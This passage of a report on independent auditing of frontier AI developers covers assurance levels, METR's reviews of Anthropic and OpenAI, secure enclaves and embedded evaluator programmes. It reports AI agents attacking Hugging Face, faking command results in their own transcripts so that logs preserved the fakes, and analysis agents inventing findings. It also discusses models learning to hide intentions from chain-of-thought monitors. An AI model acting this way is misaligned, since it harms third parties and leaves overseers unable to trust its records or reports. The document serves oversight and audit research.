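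Most of these are much more useful in combination. A policy may require the safety team to approve each release, and a decision record may show that it approved the latest one. The auditor could then learn from an interview that the team had only one afternoon to decide.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can't examine everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much they can rely on an audit. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which cover only what an evaluator needs to test a model. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

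| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with chain of thought and token probabilities; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
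| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; past incidents; decision records; interviews across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
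| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor takes formal company statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but still assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas are typical. A claim about *all* internal use therefore seems to need AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for treaties, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

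They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already possible and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Practice fell far short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, including to the chain of thought and internal documents. Evaluators mostly tested models and rarely examined how a company managed risk. They usually tested only once, even though developers kept updating their systems. Developers report outside testing inconsistently and sometimes don't name the evaluators, so their survey may have missed some private arrangements.

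Access widened in 2026, at least for METR. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, four developers gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence about how well they could control their AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself. In late July, OpenAI let METR start investigating an incident from inside its offices, and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the incidents involving Claude. All three arrangements were voluntary and involved METR, so they are weak evidence that access has improved for anyone else.

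### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues name a METR review from October 2025 as one of the first AAL-1 audits, though three of the paper's co-authors work at METR. METR was reviewing a report in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would, on their own initiative, commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which describes in unusual detail what METR could and could not check.

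Some of the risk depended on Anthropic as well as on its models. A model trying to corrupt its successor's training data, for example, would have to get past whatever precautions the company took. METR thought existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage at a company that took no precautions. Anthropic's report didn't explain how the company had judged the difficulty, which METR considered a significant gap.

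Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a critical review by one of its own teams. It supplied sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 did not need the safeguards it reserves for more autonomous models. METR was also allowed to ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. Two of them were that the company had not trained the model to hide an ability and had not penalised it for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to stop writing about its bad intentions without giving them up.

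Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have learned this from the model's reasoning, since reasoning that looks harmless proves little. The discovery gave METR more reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its intentions. But METR still judged the risk to be very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

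METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but a single interview can't reveal much about a large company.

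METR received Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power it used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, along with some of the method, but could not directly check this figure either. Effective computing power takes improved algorithms into account as well as added hardware. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a claim to have found nothing worrying is reliable only if the search was thorough.

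Access to the unredacted text let METR check what Anthropic had removed from the public version. The redactions were small and covered topics such as training methods and training data filtering. METR found them justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, because METR's own conclusion relied on that evidence.

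The review also improved the report before anyone outside saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In the Anthropic review, METR assessed an argument that the company had already written. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR had to work out what had happened while OpenAI was still investigating. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the work, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader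 pattern.

The investigators planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' messages |

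The agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, and OpenAI provided the full record late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators used this record to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six.

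Fifteen messages were too few to measure the gap precisely, but enough to show that a lot was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. METR had asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI had said this would take substantial extra time. After its own check, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, selected with a simple keyword search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and believed they could attribute six more.

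The extra transcripts corrected mistakes and revealed new facts. The investigators had thought that a word in many of the messages was the name of a project stage, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They also learned that agents had faked the results of some commands in their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had published after the two planned days.

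Nobody could have read all this material in six days. The transcripts often contained many millions of tokens each. If they averaged five million, the full set would total 6.5 billion, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 180 working years to finish. The investigators therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, searching the full set 12 times for different kinds of behaviour. At OpenAI's original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, 12 passes through 6.5 billion tokens would take more than 32 hours. OpenAI raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to a little over three hours, and provided about $400,000 worth of free use.

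METR considers this reliance on AI a serious limitation. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were reading about, which could make bad behaviour seem more innocent. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

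The model behind the other 95% was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done but not test whether it would behave the same way in slightly different circumstances. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and speak to staff, and they interviewed nine researchers. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could check their reconstructed timeline.

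OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes this. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In the 2025 review, by contrast, Anthropic's check before publication led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

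The investigation doesn't exactly match any of the four assurance levels. The investigators had far more records of one incident than an AAL-1 auditor would expect, but they spent days on the investigation, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months, and they did not assess OpenAI's safety practices in general.

### Could a developer hide the important records?

An auditor who depends on the developer's records may see only what the developer wants to show, and neither the Anthropic case nor the OpenAI case rules this out. Anthropic corrected its answer about training because it searched again and reported what it found. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR's review describes no independent check that would have exposed the error. OpenAI likewise supplied both the transcripts and the messages that METR compared them with.

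The comparison is still good evidence that sampling is effective against honest mistakes and careless selection. To hide an event, a developer would have had to remove it from two large records without leaving a mismatch. Sampling is much stronger if the auditor chooses the sample and at least one of the records comes from a system the developer can't edit.

Tamper-evident logs are meant to give auditors a record that the developer can't secretly change. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. The auditor keeps a copy of the latest code, so the developer can't secretly rebuild the whole chain. Brundage and colleagues reserve this kind of logging across all of a company's systems for AAL-4, which they consider infeasible today.

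A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries. In more than 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked command results before the system recorded them, so such a log would have preserved the fakes. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it acknowledges that it could have missed better fakes. Auditors of AI agents therefore need records from outside both the agents' reach and the developer's control.

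Private interviews can reveal gaps that records don't show, if the auditor chooses whom to interview and speaks to enough people. Employees also need a safe way to approach the auditor. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle over the sabotage report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage. That answer is weak evidence because an employee who distrusted the company might not have reported a violation to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for people who disclose hidden activity.

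They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Applying this rule to OpenAI's deactivated model would be harsh, since there are good security reasons to restrict access to a model that has just attacked another company. Auditors who need the developer's invitation to return will also find the rule hard to apply.

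## Can secure hardware and controlled interfaces satisfy both sides?

An evaluator who wants to look inside a model usually needs only the results of calculations on the weights, such as activations or a test score, rather than a copy of the model. The developer seldom needs to read the test questions. Much of the conflict between deep access and secrecy is therefore technical, since a machine that neither side can spy on could do the calculation and give each side only its own part of the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports firm academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access. It also acknowledges trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, and a gap between what is possible and what is in use.

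Secure hardware and controlled interfaces help much less when one side needs to know what the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator trying to explain why a behaviour arose may have to learn how the developer trained the model, and no hardware or interface can give the evaluator that information while also keeping it from them.

### Research APIs and supervised rooms

A research API keeps the model on the developer's servers but returns more than text. The evaluator sends a prompt and names the signals it wants, such as the activations of layer 40. The server checks the request against a list of permitted signals and a limit on volume, runs the prompt and returns the activations. The evaluator could also send a vector for the server to add to the activations, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

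Software for this already exists. *vLLM-Lens* describes an open-source tool from UK AISI that ran a full evaluation on models of 27 billion to 1 trillion weights in under six minutes each. The tool works only with the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so it supports a fairly small share of the techniques for studying a model's internals.

The developer has to choose the signals carefully, because some combinations give the weights away. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y = Wx. If x contains 16,384 numbers, an evaluator can collect 16,384 independent inputs and their outputs, arrange them as the columns of two matrices X and Y, and calculate

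W = YX⁻¹.

The final layer of a language model is usually linear, so an API that returned both the vector entering that layer and the logits leaving it would let a user recover the layer's weights, apart from rounding errors, after about 16,384 tokens.

Like an ordinary API, a research API still exposes every prompt to the developer.

A supervised room gives the evaluator more freedom. The evaluator's staff come to the developer's premises, hand in their phones and laptops, and use a computer that can reach the model but not the internet. They can fine-tune the model, read any activation and change their plans as they go. The developer's staff supervise the session and check any notes or results before anyone takes them out of the building. Visitors might still remember a clever training method, although a terabyte of weights is too much to memorise.

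*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site evaluation is common in other fields, such as nuclear power. However, working in a supervised room still exposes the evaluator's test to the developer, because the test runs on the developer's computers. Evaluators also can't use their usual tools unless the developer agrees to install them.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer at the same time. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe broadly the same sequence:

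1. **Loading.** The two sides agree on the software for the test, and one of them starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud server. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. **Remote attestation.** The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which never leaves the enclave and can unlock it. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. Each side also supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
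3. **Key release.** The developer encrypts the weights and uses the enclave's public key to make sure that only this enclave can decrypt them. The evaluator does the same with its questions and scoring code.
4. **Run.** The enclave decrypts both sides' files inside its protected memory and runs the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a sandbox stops the test and the model's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
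5. **Output.** Only the agreed result leaves. The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

A matching hash is useful only if the evaluator knows what the software does. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. But developers may want to hide parts of the code that runs their model, and evaluators may want to hide how they score answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code that use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

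Schnabl and colleagues also use enclaves to guard against developers testing one model and releasing another. Their enclave signs a statement linking the test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. The developer may have other reasons to do so, since Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference sets out principles for using enclaves to protect customers' data as well as model weights.

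### Replacing trust in hardware with mathematics

Cryptographic methods could remove the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. One of them, secure multi-party computation, splits each secret into random-looking shares. Suppose the developer's secret weight is 7, the evaluator's secret input is 5, and counting starts again at 0 after 99. The developer splits 7 into 93 and 14, and the evaluator splits 5 into 61 and 44. The developer's computer adds 93 and 61 to get 54, and the evaluator's computer adds 14 and 44 to get 58. Adding 54 and 58 gives 12, the correct sum, but neither side has seen the other's number.

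Each computer can do additions alone, but multiplications require the computers to exchange messages. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs about a trillion multiplications per token. Homomorphic encryption avoids these exchanges by letting the developer run the model on questions that stay encrypted throughout, but each operation takes far more computation than it would on unencrypted numbers.

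A zero-knowledge proof would catch a developer that swapped models. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. It then answers the evaluator's prompts and attaches a proof that those weights produced the answers. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. In the basic version, however, the developer has to read the prompts to answer them.

Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which is also slow. Cryptography may be more practical for narrower tasks, such as checking whether an evaluator's questions appear in a developer's training data without revealing the questions or the data.

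### The glass-box proposal

A standard enclave test returns scores, but evaluators may also want to study activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes what it calls de facto glass-box access. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator works through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that provides signals for analysis without revealing the raw weights. Any data the evaluator takes out passes through a controlled exit. This access is meant to detect problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove.

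The paper presents a formal threat model and claims only that the controlled exit bounds the risk of extraction, not that it eliminates it. Limiting the volume of data that can leave gives a simple bound. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the exit lets out at most 1 GB, the evaluator can take no more than 0.1% of the weights' total size. But ten evaluations with the same limit could release 10 GB, so the developer has to track the total across all evaluations. A volume limit also doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers and their sizes, which would fit in a short text message. The exit therefore also has to check what the data contain.

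The paper proposes three ways to host the system, each spreading trust differently between the parties, to encourage more developers to take part. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the instrumentation interface still needs to be built and tested. It recommends a small pilot facility.

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tested a similar design. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), it ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and read the activations with UK AISI's vLLM-Lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in a good result.

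Encryption slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with vLLM-Lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings that help explain the difference:

| How the model runs | Without enclave encryption | With enclave encryption | Slowdown from encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One operation at a time, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

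Normally, the GPU records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them after a single instruction. vLLM-Lens can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to issue each operation separately. Encryption mostly slows communication between the main processor and the GPU, so it adds much more delay when they communicate hundreds of times per token.

The percentages understate how much inspecting a model's internals slows it down. The encrypted run with vLLM-Lens took 4.9 times as long as ordinary use without encryption. Most of the slowdown comes from how vLLM-Lens works, since it made the model 3.5 times slower even without encryption. As a partial remedy, McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest issuing operations separately only for the layers under study. An evaluator could also run most of its test at full speed and use vLLM-Lens only on suspicious cases.

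### From a toy model to Gemini

The first trials of complete evaluations in enclaves were very small. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with UK AISI and Anthropic on a pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret. Each side gave the other a mock version of its files to write code against. Both then reviewed and approved the code before it ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

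Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave. However, it was too small to show much about speed, and it exposed the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide.

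In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues measured speed with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that they compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors because Amazon's enclave system did not support GPUs.

| | Enclave on four processor cores | Four processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
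|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper says the benchmarks cost 21.7 times as much to run as on a GPU, but that figure matches the processors without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test producing 100 million tokens would take about 630 days in the enclave, compared with less than six on the GPU.

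The enclave caused little of the delay, since the same four cores were only about 10% faster without it. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to help a lot, but noted that they didn't yet support multiple GPUs. Pour Demain's test on eight GPUs suggests that this limitation is largely gone, at least for models that fit on one machine.

In August 2026, Google announced the first trial in which both the developer and the evaluators kept secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite one after the other. AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts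 about harmful content in the country.

The model ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, so at one byte per weight it could have had at most 80 billion weights, about a tenth as many as GLM-5.1. Trask and colleagues did not publish the test scores or a measurement of how much the enclave slowed the model, but they cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical paper gives reason to be more cautious about that claim. Some of Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

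In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave and get an identical copy. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the trial replaced only part of the trust that an ordinary contract requires. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with a separate attestation service, would be a considerable improvement.

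NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

### What an enclave cannot settle

Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of models with trillions of weights to require clusters of enclaves linked across multiple machines, which they have not yet tried. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that such clusters could leak information through the timing of messages between GPUs.

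Enclaves also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in one enclave-based service, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. In one case, the service loaded configuration files after calculating the hashes, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the hashes. People with physical access to a machine may be able to use other attacks, such as memory aliasing, a published attack cited by Schnabl and colleagues that makes two addresses point to the same memory. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that the technology lacks security certifications but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. It therefore seems reasonable to use enclaves alongside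 contracts and background checks, but not to replace them.

Enclaves work best when the evaluator knows in advance what it wants to run, but an investigator following a lead may need to see one result before choosing the next question. If each question took 28 minutes to agree on, as in the 2024 pilot, approvals alone would take 93 hours for 200 questions. The two sides can avoid most of this delay by approving a set of tools in advance, as in the glass-box proposal, but the evaluator still can't use a technique that nobody thought to include.

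*Auditor in a box* presents a more flexible alternative, in which an open-source language model inside an enclave carries out agreed commands on private data. The model could read confidential files and report only its conclusion, but its mistakes would be hard to catch because the evaluator couldn't check that conclusion against the files. METR, by contrast, could check its AI agents' work on the Hugging Face attack against the original transcripts.

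The results can also reveal confidential information, even if the enclave works perfectly. Trask and colleagues illustrate secure computation with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One comparison reveals little. But if one millionaire could repeat it with false balances, halving the range each time, 30 comparisons would reveal the other's balance to the nearest dollar, up to about $1 billion. An evaluator that can run unlimited tests on a model could similarly work out something the developer wanted to hide, so the two sides have to limit the number of tests as well as what each one returns.

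Returning only a total score would reduce the leak, but evaluators often need the model's full answers to spot cheating or faulty questions. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. When evaluators see the full answers, a developer worried about distillation would gain little from the enclave, because the evaluator gets the same text it would get through an API. The developer also cannot watch for dangerous behaviour during the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. However, the hashes they describe record the software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring it throughout the run to catch tampering during the test.

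Even a perfect enclave would leave most of an auditor's questions about the company unanswered. An attestation can prove that a filter was running during a test, but not whether the company's staff use the model with the filter switched off. A developer could load its incident logs into an enclave for an auditor's software to search, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer to include all of them.

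## How do the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI differ?

An evaluator who wants to follow a lead through a company's records, or ask an engineer what a log entry means, has to work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow this.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Anthropic pledged "employee-level access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match that pledge, but his own phrase was "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

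Employees of a large company don't all have the same access, so both phrases leave unclear which employees' access the evaluators' should match. Anthropic chose its own risk assessment teams as the standard, while OpenAI decides what access each outside group needs for its assignment.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15, after negotiations in which both developers sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Reuters describes three tiers of access, which Anthropic is still developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

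METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could be more useful than the hardware, because evaluators who work in the building can hear about problems they would not have known to ask about. When METR published its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it had interviewed only one employee.

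Accounts differ on what METR can't see. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published the same day, instead lists the first two and only certain details of the architecture as grounds for redaction.

METR can study the architecture and take it into account if it is only subject to redaction, then leave it out of the published report. If the architecture is off limits, METR may have to guess at it. An evaluator who didn't know about GPT-6 Astra's looped architecture, for example, could trust the model's written reasoning too much.

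Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Readers would have to take METR's word that the redaction was unjustified, but they would at least know the redaction existed. METR had much weaker publication rights when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and come with more limited access and publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business,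 that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and granted the access voluntarily.

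### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had tried a small version of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

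OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. Under Anthropic's scheme, it would be unusual to combine such deep access with publication rights close to those of the lowest tier.

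Anthropic also had some experience of this kind of work. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

### OpenAI's terms

On September 22, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to address findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies such a period, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The case for delay is weaker if a model is found to deceive its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

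OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

OpenAI also said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, which he thinks the programme fails to meet.

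**Apollo Research.** Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. They are to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

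OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Apollo will also see results from reinforcement learning, including rewards and any available reasoning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would struggle to check the reason for a refusal without seeing the material.

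OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people worked on a training run and five of them know about a serious problem. If Apollo interviewed 20 people at random, its chance of reaching at least one of the five would be

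1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. A helpful company could do much better than this by approving the people who know the most, while a dishonest one could reduce the chance to zero by leaving all five off the list. Any of the five could still approach Apollo, but they could not discuss the problem without OpenAI finding out.

Apollo also can't publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal company statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that one stage of training penalised a model for writing about cheating, Apollo could publish this if it found the penalty in the training records. If the relevant records fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would need a formal statement. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions,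 but could not repeat what the engineer said.

This rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or describe something that happened only in an experiment. But interviews are most useful for learning what the records leave out, and Apollo will depend most on OpenAI to confirm that information.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

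OpenAI plans to conduct two assessments with METR. The first covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and use the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The second will cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement so far.

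OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for alignment assessments, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That proposal, from October, described a comprehensive way to study the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Ideally, outside researchers would have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions. A review of one run, however large, can't show whether other runs produced worse behaviour.

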